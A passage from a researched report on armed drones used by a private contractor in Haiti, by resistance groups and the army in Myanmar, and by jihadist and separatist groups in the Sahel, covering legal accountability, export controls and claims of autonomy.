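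There is little sign of enforcement. In February 2026 BINUH said it had no indication that anyone was investigating the deaths and injuries from drones. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs widely used drones of their own, but a case is open over an alleged drone purchase by gang members in the Dominican Republic. Prosecutors have released 23 of the 36 people implicated, and BINUH reported no significant progress in the case.

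**The American export licence.** American companies need a State Department licence to provide defence services abroad, including training foreign forces to use weapons. The top American diplomat in Haiti told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the department had licensed Vectus. This requirement is the strongest legal control on the company in this case, because selling such services without a licence is a crime and the department can attach conditions to a licence or revoke it. The terms are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether this licence limits whom the company may help to kill.

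American officials do not seem to use the licence to supervise Vectus. One of them told Reuters in July 2026 that the US government had no oversight of the company's operations, and that Americans working for it in Haiti did not have to disclose their activities. The State Department issued the licence, but Michael Kozak, a senior official there, told Congress that month that the United States relied for casualty reports on human rights organisations, which have criticised the campaign.

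At the same hearing Colonel Justin Gorkowski, who co-leads an American team overseeing the Gang Suppression Force, called the Task Force "a tremendous partner" and announced that one of its officers would join the Gang Suppression Force's operations centre. He said the strikes were becoming more discriminating and that the necessary oversight was in place. *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince’s ‘Drone War’ in Haiti* (Isenberg, 2026), a reposted article, covers a congressman's call for more scrutiny. American law bars aid to foreign security units where there is credible information that they have committed gross human rights violations. This could affect the Haitian police, whom the United States helps to fund, but it does not govern a company that Haiti itself hired.

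**The Montreux Document.** The document relies on the contracting, territorial and home states to check one another, but here Haiti is both the contracting and the territorial state. The government that hired Vectus would also have to license it, monitor it and prosecute its staff. Haiti was not a participating state in early 2024. The home state is the United States, where Vectus is based. It licenses exports of military services, which is one of the document's good practices. The document also recommends that home states monitor the companies they license, but the official told Reuters that the United States was not doing this.

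Responsibility is clearer than it was for Wagner in Libya. The Task Force is the prime minister's own unit, so its killings are very probably Haiti's acts under international law, whoever flew the drones. Families of those killed could therefore claim against Haiti, first in its own courts and then in the Inter-American system, whose human rights court Haiti has recognised. That court can order a state to pay compensation, but it has no jurisdiction over Vectus.

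None of the reports on the campaign describes Vectus as a member of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). The Code's limits on force would almost certainly have kept a member from taking this contract. Those limits would also cover the helicopters that CNN saw foreign contractors flying in an assault on gang positions. Haiti's government wanted a company that would attack, so it had no reason to ask for membership.

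Under human rights law, police may kill deliberately only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch analysed videos of strikes on people who did not appear to be violent or to pose an imminent threat, and concluded that some strikes were apparently deliberate extrajudicial killings. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in October 2025 that the strikes were disproportionate and probably unlawful. His office later warned that they could amount to targeted killings.

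Gorkowski gave the main answer to this when he told Congress that Haiti was "a war situation". If the violence is an armed conflict, government forces may attack fighters without first trying to arrest them. The argument is serious because thousands of people die each year and some gangs are organised enough to govern territory. An expert quoted in ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the gang that held the district of Carrefour had "a very strong system of internal governance". But many gang members may be recruits or lookouts who do no fighting, and the laws of war would protect them from attack.

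The choice between the two bodies of law matters most for a strike on a gang member walking down a street unarmed, and much less for the strike in Simon Pelé. Even under the laws of war, the attackers would have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians, and a party where a gang was giving presents to children was bound to have many children nearby. Nobody has explained publicly whether the pilot or whoever approved the strike knew about the children. Article 47's definition of a mercenary does not apply under either body of law, because Haiti is not at war with another state.

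### The case for the campaign

The campaign's defenders point out that the police were losing, that the Kenyan-led mission had failed to reach even half its planned size, and that gangs were close to taking the whole capital. Prince told CNN that at the start the police lost a truck and its occupants every week, and that drones and quicker air support had ended this. The United Nations, which has criticised the strikes, reported in September 2026 that security operations had helped to halt the gangs' expansion in Port-au-Prince and to clear some areas. These gains came before the Salvadoran troops arrived, so the Task Force and the police can claim some of the credit.

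The gains have since grown. On 19 November police and Task Force members, including Vectus staff, raided Martissant, a district on the main road to the south that gangs had fought over since 2021. Police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members and no civilians, but nobody had independently confirmed either claim, according to Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026). In early December, Haitian and Salvadoran forces and Vectus retook a power plant and the coast guard headquarters in Carrefour, and residents posted videos celebrating the attack. When Raineri asked a cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years whether the drones also did some good, he spread his arms in resignation and nodded. He credited them with helping police take a strategic checkpoint in the hills near Kenscoff, south of the capital.

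The same cleric doubted that soldiers and police had enough people to hold the territory they had taken. By autumn 2026, according to BINUH, gang members were gradually returning to the Bel Air and La Saline districts, which security forces had driven them out of earlier that year. Prince had promised to open the road from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien within a year, but gang checkpoints still blocked it 18 months later. By March 2026 the drones had not killed a major gang leader and security forces had not captured one, but Global Initiative found that the strikes forced leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks harder.

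The gangs have adapted in ways that make the strikes more dangerous for everyone else. Leaders surround themselves with civilians, and gangs under attack leave their youngest members behind with orders to fight to the end, a police commander told CNN. Gangs have also moved into farming areas they had mostly left alone. In Kenscoff, a gang massacred at least 47 residents in the summer of 2026, apparently to gain leverage over the Task Force. Defenders can fairly reply that gangs massacred people long before the drones, but the Kenscoff killings still show that the campaign has caused harm that no count of drone victims includes.

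The recent advances are also hard to credit to drones in particular. El Salvador's president sent some 2,500 troops after gangs attacked an earlier group of his soldiers in late October, and the largest gains followed. The Gang Suppression Force, which fights the same gangs, says it uses drones only for reconnaissance. On 2 December it announced that it had arrested 40 suspected gang members in a single operation north of the airport. This weakens the argument that Haiti had to choose between explosive drones and surrender, although one operation is not a fair test of the two methods. Military success would not answer the complaint about secrecy either, because the government could keep its drones and still disclose who approves each strike and investigate the deaths of children.

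## Myanmar since 2021: resistance groups that build their own drones

In Haiti, a company brought armed drones to a government that could not defeat its enemies, but in Myanmar the rebels were bombing army posts with converted farm and camera drones more than two years before the army took up the same methods. The rebels made many of the aircraft themselves.

The war began with a coup on 1 February 2021, when the army ousted the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. The army then killed more than 500 people in a few months to crush the protests, and many protesters took up arms. Their new units, most of them known as People's Defence Forces (PDFs), are loosely linked to the National Unity Government, a shadow government that considers itself the lawful one. They fight alongside ethnic armies that have sought self-rule in the borderlands for decades. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies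 in Asia Pacific* gives a figure of more than 3,300 armed groups fighting the army, which must include many village units.

Few of the new units had proper weapons. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London School of Economics, describes an army of 350,000 with jets and artillery facing groups that sometimes had almost no guns or ammunition. Drones were the cheapest way for these groups to hit a fortified post without storming it.

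### Counting the strikes

Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups since the coup, according to the UNIDIR study *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026). The most detailed public count is in ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). The count begins with a strike in December 2021 in Pale township, in the central Sagaing region. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in over 600 places.

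ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as one event, so the true number of attacks is much higher, even excluding those it records as battles. Counting drone events by both sides, ACLED ranked Myanmar third in the world, behind Ukraine and Russia. Arnold ranks it second because he treats Ukraine and Russia as one war. ZMINA cites a later ACLED total of 4,704 drone events from January 2021 to October 2025. The increase probably reflects a broader definition as well as heavier fighting.

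These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate by Horsey and colleagues that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa. If both counts measured the same thing, armed groups in that region would have carried out nearly 19,000 attacks while Myanmar's carried out 2,100. The counts probably cover different periods or use different definitions of an attack.

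The groups first struck convoys, checkpoints and camps, and later more valuable targets. On 4 April 2024 drones hit the capital, Naypyidaw. The resistance said a fire at an air base there had killed two soldiers, and the army said it had shot down seven drones. Four days later five drones attacked a regional headquarters in Mawlamyine while the army's second-in-command, Soe Win, was visiting. In November 2024 the groups used 24 drones to attack an air base and an infantry base in Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. That raid took almost a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones in trials and in the attack.

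Harm to civilians is much better documented for the army's drones than for the resistance's. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 army drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians. The civilian share is so high partly because the total excludes fighters killed by drones in battle. ACLED gives no death toll for resistance strikes, so its figures cannot be used to compare the two sides. Resistance drones have also hurt civilians. In November 2023 an army jammer cut the link to an armed drone over the northern town of Muse, and the drone fell on a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) also reports a drone attack on a passenger aircraft at Myitkyina, in the north, which the army blamed on resistance groups.

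### Workshops without an arms supplier

Farmers in Myanmar were using Chinese drones to spray crops before the coup, so many villages had the machines and people who could fly them. Fighters bought more online and brought them in from China and Thailand. Young people who had fled the cities learned from online manuals and videos. Groups posted films of their strikes on Facebook and TikTok to attract recruits and donations. Fulcrum's *Resistance Forces in Myanmar* describes a typical case from October 2022, when a People's Defence Force (PDF) in Natogyi released footage of a strike that it said had killed five soldiers.

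Some units then specialised. The Federal Wings and Cloud Wings fly drones for the Karen National Union, an ethnic organisation on the Thai border. Another group, Shar Htoo Waw, trains and supplies other units. *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar*, a visitor's account in Geopolitical Monitor, describes the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force's huts under camouflage netting, with stations for building, painting, repairing and programming drones, and a bomb shelter under each one. The unit's leader was 27. Drone units have also given women and young people new roles in the resistance, according to the Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*.

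Su Mon Thant, an ACLED analyst quoted in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, credits drones with winning the small PDFs respect and cooperation from the better-armed ethnic armies. The largest result was Operation 1027, which three ethnic armies known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance launched in Shan State, in the north-east, on 27 October 2023. They had been buying farm drones in bulk for months, and PDFs with drone experience joined them. Arnold estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the operation. By the end of 2024, resistance groups held over 40 percent of the country.

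The alliance also succeeded because it had prepared well, its enemy was exhausted, and it used artillery captured at one base to attack the next. But it had no air force, and without drones it would have had great difficulty attacking hilltop forts that the army had spent decades building.

Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo attribute the spread to commercial components, freely available knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing it, and improvised production. They warn that this poses problems for existing arms control. UN investigators in Libya could trace a helicopter from one owner to the next by its serial number, but a farm drone shipped to a rebel army looks the same as one shipped to a rice farmer until a workshop turns it into a weapon, and nobody can confiscate the knowledge needed to make that change. Governments can still restrict the parts, which mattered a great deal in Myanmar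 because most of them came from a single country.

### Evidence of autonomy

The evidence clearly shows that the resistance groups fly piloted drones, but not that they use more autonomous ones. The best evidence is how the drones respond to jamming. ACLED reports that when the army cuts the radio link, a drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. A drone that picked its own targets would have continued its mission without the link.

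Some resistance drones plausibly follow pre-set routes, but this is unconfirmed. Several groups have sent small fixed-wing aircraft against distant air bases, and such attacks often rely on a programmed destination. In *UAV attack on Myanmar capital part of co-ordinated effort, says official*, Kadidal describes the aircraft in the Naypyidaw attack as 3D-printed and made in Myanmar, and quotes the National Unity Government's explanation that the raid was part of an effort to coordinate drone operations. The explanation concerned coordination between units and did not cover how the aircraft navigated.

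Accounts of Operation 1027 use the word "swarm" for large numbers of drones attacking at once. None describes drones that shared information or divided up tasks, so these were not coordinated swarms. The programming station in the Karenni workshop is not evidence of targeting software, since even a manually piloted drone needs some programming. Nobody has credibly reported a resistance group using tracking or machine vision to choose a target, and even rumours of it are rare.

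The only sentence that could point to an autonomous weapon is about the army's kamikaze drones, which ACLED writes "will hover, identify targets, and then launch their own attacks". Taken literally, this describes a weapon that selects and strikes targets without human control. It could equally describe a pilot who watches the camera, spots someone and dives the drone at them, which is how most such drones work. ACLED does not mention any software, so the sentence is at most an unsupported claim of autonomy.

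Arnold and Narang (2025) also disagree about whether the resistance has used fibre-optic drones, which a person still steers but jammers cannot affect. Arnold writes that the resistance did not adopt them even in 2025, while Narang, in a monograph for an Indian military think tank, says that some groups did. There are 3,300 groups, so a few may well have tried them without Arnold hearing of it.

This makes Myanmar a useful test of the idea that jamming pushes fighters towards autonomy. Its rebels had workshops and technically trained volunteers, and from 2024 they faced jammers at most major bases. They became more cautious, flew less or went back to infantry attacks. One small group in Sagaing gave up drones after losing seven. Apparently the rebels either lacked the means to write software that recognises a soldier or valued it less than ammunition.

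### The army catches up

The army had flown Chinese-made military drones for years, mainly for surveillance, but it was slow to see how useful cheap ones could be. That changed after its defeats in late 2023. It bought between 2,000 and 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024 and set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare that July, with Chinese and Russian help. Resistance groups found that some of the army's improvised drones closely resembled their own, which suggests that its engineers copied them, though ACLED thinks both sides may have taken the designs from the same outside sources.

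In January 2024, according to DW, resistance groups were responsible for more than 130 drone strike events and the army for five or six. By February 2025 the army was ahead. Myanmar Peace Monitor counted 55 events from 1 January to 25 February 2026, 40 by the army and 12 by the People's Defence Forces (PDFs). The army's strikes hit civilians in 26 cases. This count is probably far from complete, so the proportions matter more than the totals.

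Jammers contributed as much to the decline as the new drones. The army expanded jamming from a few sites to nearly all its major bases, and most groups could not afford to respond. The Centre on Armed Groups also attributes the decline to decentralised units, which were good at inventing things but whose drone warfare fragmented command and made large coordinated operations difficult. Arnold sees complacency in groups that kept using the tactics that had worked in 2023.

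Jamming also had drawbacks for the army. When resistance fighters besieged the army's last base in the western town of Falam, the army kept its jammers on throughout, and the attackers took the base with small arms. Arnold finds that the army's drones helped it retake several towns and highways in 2025 but were much less useful in the countryside, where it recovered little.

The resistance groups have lost their advantage in drones but can still attack with them. In June 2026 a resistance coalition in the Magway region said it had used a drone to destroy an army transport helicopter that was preparing to take off, according to Burma News International's *Mi-17 helicopter hit by drone strike in central Myanmar*. In September the National Unity Government said its forces had attacked the air base that shares a compound with Mandalay's international airport, forcing the airport to close, as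 Rising (2026) reported in *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*. The Arakan Army, a powerful ethnic force from the west, now uses electronic warfare to bring down the army's drones, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* (2026). These are mostly claims by the groups themselves, although the airport closure would be hard to fabricate.

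The army has kept adapting as well. In July 2026 it held exercises with Russian troops that included anti-drone warfare (Burma News International, *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert*, 2026). UN investigators say that it increasingly bombs from drones, gyrocopters and motorised paragliders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026). Some paraglider pilots allegedly switch off their engines as they approach, so that people on the ground get little or no warning.

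### Border controls and sanctions

China's restrictions on drones and parts had more effect on the resistance than any rule of international law. Beijing had limited exports of some drones since September 2023, when it also banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. It tightened enforcement on the Myanmar border only after the army, through a deputy minister, asked it to in September 2024. Arnold dates the clampdown to November. The price of a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 by mid-2025.

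The clampdown explains only part of the increase. Myanmar's currency had fallen, and China had closed some border crossings, which forced smugglers onto longer routes. DW reports that supplies slowed but did not stop. The drop in resistance strikes also coincided with the spread of jammers, and no one has separated the effect of the jammers from that of the clampdown.

The restrictions were also one-sided, because the army was buying thousands of Chinese drones while parts became scarce for the rebels. The Chinese government denies direct sales, according to Aung Thura (2025) in *Myanmar*, but if it can cut off supplies to the rebels, it could presumably act against resellers who supply the army. China sided with the army because it feared for its pipelines and investments if the army collapsed. The example gives little encouragement to anyone who wants export controls to protect civilians.

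Thailand has enforced its own rules, though the known cases are small. On 21 July 2026 police searched a parcel company in the border town of Mae Sot, seized four FPV drones and components, and arrested a Myanmar national, according to Burma News International's *Thai Authorities Seize Advanced Drones Intended for Smuggling into Myanmar* (2026). Thai pressure has also affected which weapons the army uses, according to resistance officials quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). They say the army replaced its artillery south of Myawaddy with FPV attack drones from 7 November, after stray shells landed in Thailand and Bangkok protested. They also cite the army's heavy infantry losses as a reason.

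Unlike Libya and Haiti, Myanmar is under no UN arms embargo. In June 2021 the General Assembly called on states to prevent the flow of arms into the country, but such resolutions are not binding, and Russia and China can each veto an embargo in the Security Council. Western governments have sanctioned generals, arms dealers and the state oil and gas company, but these sanctions do not bind the army's main suppliers, and the United States lifted some of them in July 2025. The sanctions may have made drones more attractive to the army, which, according to ACLED, invested in them partly because it was short of foreign currency for jet fuel. Sanctions were meant to cause that kind of shortage, though the wrecked economy would probably have done so anyway.

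### Asking the groups themselves

Export controls try to cut off sales to armed groups, while Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, asks the groups to make promises. Armed groups cannot join treaties, so since 2000 it has offered them Deeds of Commitment instead. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes these as public, unilateral declarations by which a group accepts a set of humanitarian rules. The group's political and military leaders sign in Geneva, in the room where diplomats adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the cantonal government keeps the document. Governments can tolerate the scheme because signing does not change the group's legal status.

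Geneva Call usually works with a group for years first, helping it revise its internal code of conduct. It then requires that the group have a chain of command through which orders reach every level, and that it give Geneva Call's staff free access to its territory. After signing the Deed, the two sides agree on a plan with deadlines for steps such as issuing orders or training fighters. If Geneva Call confirms a violation, it privately presses the group's leadership to correct it. In the worst cases it could publicize the violation or repudiate the Deed, but it has never done either.

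Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, explain that such a scheme exists because treaties rarely provide any way to check what armed groups do, and the few mechanisms they do provide are weak. Both worked for Geneva Call, but few lawyers would dispute the point.

The landmine Deed, the oldest of the five, has the best record. Dozens of groups have signed it. Sudan's southern rebels signed in 2001, and the government they were fighting ratified the Mine Ban Treaty two years later. In Myanmar, the Chin National Front, which fights near the Indian border, signed in 2006 and signed two more Deeds in 2014, according to Chinland Guardian's *CNF vows to protect children and combat sexual violence*. The group later reported clearing and destroying around 3,000 mines. According to Geneva Call's *Myanmar*, six groups in the country have signed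 at least one Deed, and the organisation has contact with more than 60.

If the Chin National Front's own report is accurate, the promise led the group to give up mines it held. The promise did little for the country as a whole. Landmine Monitor, which tracks mines worldwide, recorded more than 1,000 mine casualties in Myanmar in 2023, the most of any country. Myanmar has never joined the treaty banning mines, and many of the groups that formed after the coup make their own.

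No Deed covers drones. The closest is Geneva Call's pledge to encourage armed groups not to use explosive weapons in densely populated areas, which is listed in the Agenda for Humanity, the register of pledges from a 2016 UN summit. The landmine Deed bans a whole type of weapon, but no group in Myanmar would give up its only means of attack from the air, and using a drone against a military convoy breaks no rule. A drone Deed would have to regulate how groups use drones, which is far harder to verify than the destruction of stockpiled mines.

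A pledge never to let software choose a human target would be easier to obtain, because the groups do not have such software. It would be almost impossible to check, since inspectors can count mines but can't easily tell which program a drone will run tomorrow. It might still be worth having, because leaders who had promised this publicly would find it harder to accept such software from a foreign supplier or a skilled volunteer.

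The requirement for a chain of command is a bigger problem. Known signatories include the Chin National Front, two Karenni and Mon organisations, and a Pa-Oh group. ReliefWeb's *Two armed groups undertake not to use child soldiers* names the Karenni and Mon organisations as the first anywhere to sign the Deed on children, and Geneva Call's *India* (2014) reports that the Pa-Oh group signed it in 2014. All are ethnic organisations that existed long before the coup. Many of the newer drone units are small, improvise their own weapons and answer to nobody, so they may have no leader who could sign for them and be obeyed.

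Ceasefires are another way to bind armed groups directly, and common Article 3 encourages warring parties to make special agreements. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a UNIDIR study, sets out options for mediators and monitors dealing with drones. Unlike a Deed, a ceasefire also binds the army, and each side has a reason to watch the other. One of the Three Brotherhood armies signed a China-brokered truce in January 2025. But ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) interprets the army's current peace talks with ethnic armies as a way to keep its opponents divided while it pushes into Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, where many of the PDFs are based. A truce on those terms would ground the drones of the groups that signed and free the army's for use against the rest.

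## The Sahel and Lake Chad: jihadist and separatist groups with commercial drones

Jamming took away much of the advantage Myanmar's rebels had gained from drones, but the armies of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, have done very little jamming. The armed groups they fight failed in a drone attack in September 2023 but have since used drones to strike Russian vehicles, airfields and the Malian army's drone bases.

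Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, fights the governments of Mali and Burkina Faso and raids their coastal neighbours. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led movement that wants independence for northern Mali. It is not jihadist, but it has fought alongside JNIM against the Malian army and Africa Corps, a Russian defence ministry force. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which split from Boko Haram in 2016, operates around Lake Chad, mostly in north-eastern Nigeria.

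### From filming to attack

ISWAP first used drones to scout and film. It was scouting with them by 2020 and released a propaganda video with aerial footage in 2022, according to Dass (2025) in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*. It probably began experimenting with explosives in 2022 or 2023. In December 2024 it carried out Nigeria's first armed drone attacks, sending four drones with improvised grenades against military positions in the north-east. In late October 2025 it attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once, and armed drones played a key role, according to Solano (2026) in *Drone Terror Rising*.

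Dass suggests that groups that film with drones may go on to attack with them, which would make al-Shabaab in Somalia a group to watch. The group used a drone to film and coordinate its assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020, but had not attacked with an armed drone by October 2025.

In JNIM's first armed drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two homemade bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded, according to a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. The most detailed account of JNIM's later drone use is Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, a study for a Moroccan think tank. JNIM dropped bombs from drones in Burkina Faso in January 2024, was flying FPV drones there by February 2025, and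 flew an explosive drone into an army post in Togo in April 2025.

After mid-2025 JNIM mostly went back to dropping bombs, which lets it reuse its drones. Lyammouri and Milnes concluded in July 2026 that the group had stopped advancing. That may have been premature, because analysts told Reuters that JNIM increased its one-way attacks during 2026. On 19 September explosive drones struck an army drone base at Sévaré in central Mali. allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026) attributes the attack to JNIM. Nine days later the group ambushed a convoy of Malian and Russian troops near Niono. Drones attacked before fighters moved in, and at least four Russians died, according to Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

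The FLA began using drones later than JNIM but advanced faster. Its predecessor first attacked with drones in July 2024, in a battle against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. By June 2025 the FLA was flying FPV drones with anti-tank warheads into Russian vehicles. That September it struck a site from which the army controlled its large Turkish Bayraktar drones, though pro-government sources disputed the damage. It attacks less often than JNIM but more precisely, and it is the only group in the region that publicly acknowledges a dedicated drone unit.

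The footage that the FLA and JNIM publish also raises a legal problem unrelated to autonomy. Lyammouri and Milnes write that it often shows a second or third drone hitting people, many of them already wounded, as they try to reach cover. Common Article 3 protects fighters whose wounds have put them out of action. A wounded soldier who can still fight may be a lawful target, so each video needs separate analysis, but the pilots could see whom they were attacking. Human control does not prevent such killings, but it leaves a person to prosecute, and in these cases the group itself released the footage.

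### Niamey airport and the April 2026 offensive

On the night of 28 January 2026 fighters from Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP), a separate branch of the Islamic State, rode motorcycles into Niamey, the capital of Niger. They attacked the international airport and the adjoining air base, where most of the country's military aircraft were parked. The attack damaged at least three hangars and two passenger planes, burned at least one helicopter and set an ammunition depot on fire.

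The drones' role in the Niamey attack is uncertain. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, states as fact that the group deployed nearly a dozen armed drones. But ACLED analyst Serwat (2026) notes in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* that some reports describe only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Other accounts say drones scouted for the ground force. Serwat adds that a drone strike would be the group's first in Niger, whereas Dass says it used one-way drones in a May 2025 attack at Eknewan, also in Niger, that killed 64 soldiers. The Niamey attack is good evidence that the airport was badly defended, but it reveals little about what ISSP can do from the air.

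The evidence of drone use in the joint JNIM and FLA offensive of 25 and 26 April 2026 is clearest in the northern town of Kidal. The FLA flew FPV drones at Malian and Russian positions there, and for a time it held an intact Bayraktar control station. Lyammouri and Milnes treat drone use at Sévaré, Mopti, Gao and the capital, Bamako, as only suggested. The well-documented drone strike at Sévaré came five months later. The FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four strike runs, which Lyammouri and Milnes take as a sign that the group was short of pilots, drones or both.

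### How many attacks there have been

ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM and the FLA carried out more than half of them. The magazine credits unnamed analysts and does not explain how they counted.

ACLED's more recent figures come from events its staff code from news reports, local sources and the groups' own claims. By mid-November 2026 they had recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM since 2023, or 235 including those by the FLA and its predecessors, across four countries. They had also recorded 15 by ISWAP since 2024, mostly in clashes with the Nigerian military. The counts therefore appear to include drones used in ground battles, which ACLED's category for air and drone strikes leaves out.

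By the end of 2025, JNIM had used drones 89 times, and 69 of those uses were attacks, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*. Taken at face value, the group attacked more often in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, though part of the increase may come from older attacks that ACLED added later. ACLED's count for ISWAP also includes surveillance, which accounted for six of the 16 incidents recorded by March 2026. The other ten were attacks.

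Lyammouri and Milnes counted 245 incidents in seven countries between 1 September 2023 and 3 July 2026, including those by both Islamic State branches. They used an AI model to extract details such as the weapon and the target from published reports and to flag contradictions for an analyst to check. When the reports did not give the number of drones or the pilot's skill, Lyammouri and Milnes estimated a range. ADF Magazine's analysts probably used a narrower definition or missed many attacks. If the two counts covered the same kind of event, the groups would have carried out more than 150 attacks in the first half of 2026.

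All these totals include only attacks that somebody reported. The groups like to publicise their successes, and governments have reasons to hide them, so the largest omission is probably drones that crashed in the desert.

### Where the drones and the skill came from

Most of the hardware comes from ordinary trade. Experts told Reuters that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them there, but the reporters could not determine where the groups bought them. Karen Allen (2025), of the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, suggested that Africa's illicit trade in drone parts deserves further study.

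Capture is a smaller source of drones for these groups. ISWAP has taken drones from government forces, according to Dass. But JNIM publishes detailed lists of what it seizes, and the lists from dozens of raids usually include one government drone or none, because the region's armies seem to fly few small drones from their outposts.

Skill is harder to buy than drones. Using Ukrainian training records adjusted for local conditions, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that JNIM needed about three months to prepare its first bomb drop. For the FLA's largest attack, with 25 drones in March 2026, they estimate 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. Nobody observed this training, so the estimates depend on how well the comparison with Ukraine holds. They conclude that the groups now have the skill for advanced attacks but too few drones to mount them often, and that only an industrial base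 or a state sponsor would change this. If they are right, import controls could matter a good deal, as China's controls did in Myanmar, but they would have to reach smugglers whose suppliers nobody has publicly identified.

Groups also learn from each other. Dass reports that Hussein Ghulam, a colonel linked to the FLA's drone operations, joined JNIM in mid-2024, and thinks he probably improved its drone work. JNIM had already been dropping bombs from drones for months, so his arrival does not explain how its drone bombing began. In the Lake Chad basin, UN experts reported that 13 Islamic State trainers arrived from the Middle East in late 2024 to help acquire, assemble and use drones. ISWAP's first armed drone attacks came that December. The timing is consistent with the trainers having helped, but the group had probably been experimenting for a year or more, so they may have sped up an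 existing programme. Lyammouri and Milnes find that a new method now sometimes passes from one group to another within two months.

The best-documented foreign link is with Ukraine. Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the FLA's spokesman, told Reuters that Ukrainians gave the separatists a 30-day drone course outside Mali in 2023, about ten months before the battle of Tinzaouaten. He did not name the trainers, and Reuters could not identify them. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations. After the battle, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence suggested that the rebels had received useful information, and Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine within days. Ukraine's foreign ministry has repeatedly denied supporting the rebels. On 2 November 2026 it again rejected accusations by Mali and Niger that Ukraine backs illegal armed groups.

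Ramadane's account deserves some weight because he had little to gain by admitting foreign help, and Ukraine had an obvious motive to help, since Russian troops were stationed in Mali. But his account does not prove that the Ukrainian state ran the course. If the state did run it, the contra judgment implies that Ukraine may have broken its duties towards Mali without becoming responsible for the FLA's attacks. Reuters could not establish whether any of this training reached JNIM. For other governments, that is the most important question, because UN sanctions forbid anyone to arm or train al-Qaeda's affiliates but do not cover the FLA.

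Dass sees the FLA's fibre-optic drones as further evidence of the Ukrainian connection. This argument is weak because Russian troops also used such drones widely, and the method was public knowledge by 2025.

### Fibre-optic drones and claims about AI

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera's picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers can no longer pick out the signal, and the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both.

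A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and pictures travel through the cable as light, which radio noise does not disturb. The drone also sends out no radio signal, so radio detectors will miss it. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and chooses the target, so the drone is still piloted.

The cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. Defenders can still shoot the drone down or hide from its camera.

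The FLA has had fibre-optic drones since July 2025. On 7 April 2026 it flew two drones at an army position near Aguelhok, where the defenders reportedly had a jammer. Both reached the target, but only one exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes infer that the FLA used fibre-optic cable or some other way of avoiding the jammer. The attack is the only one of their 245 cases with any report of jamming by the defenders, and fibre-optic drones account for under 2 percent of attacks. The groups have had little reason to protect their radio links, and even less reason to use drones that fly without a pilot.

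Some headlines nevertheless mention AI. In a February 2026 headline, Al Jazeera asked whether drones and AI were making armed groups harder to fight. Dutch Caribbean News ran the same text as *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, a headline that leaves out AI and better fits the article's account of JNIM's cheap drones. The AI in the title of Lyammouri and Milnes's study refers to the researchers' own use of AI to build their database and simulate attacks. ADF Magazine has also reported experts' fears that extremists will one day send out swarms of small AI drones.

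The FLA's attack on an army camp at Gao airport on 11 March 2026 is the closest thing to a swarm so far. About 25 drones came in two waves. A Russian air defence system reportedly shot down most of the first wave, and satellite pictures from the next day showed no major damage. Lyammouri and Milnes call the attack the region's first swarm by an armed group, but they use the term only to mean a large coordinated launch. Eighteen pilots flew the drones, and there is no evidence that the aircraft shared information or divided up tasks themselves.

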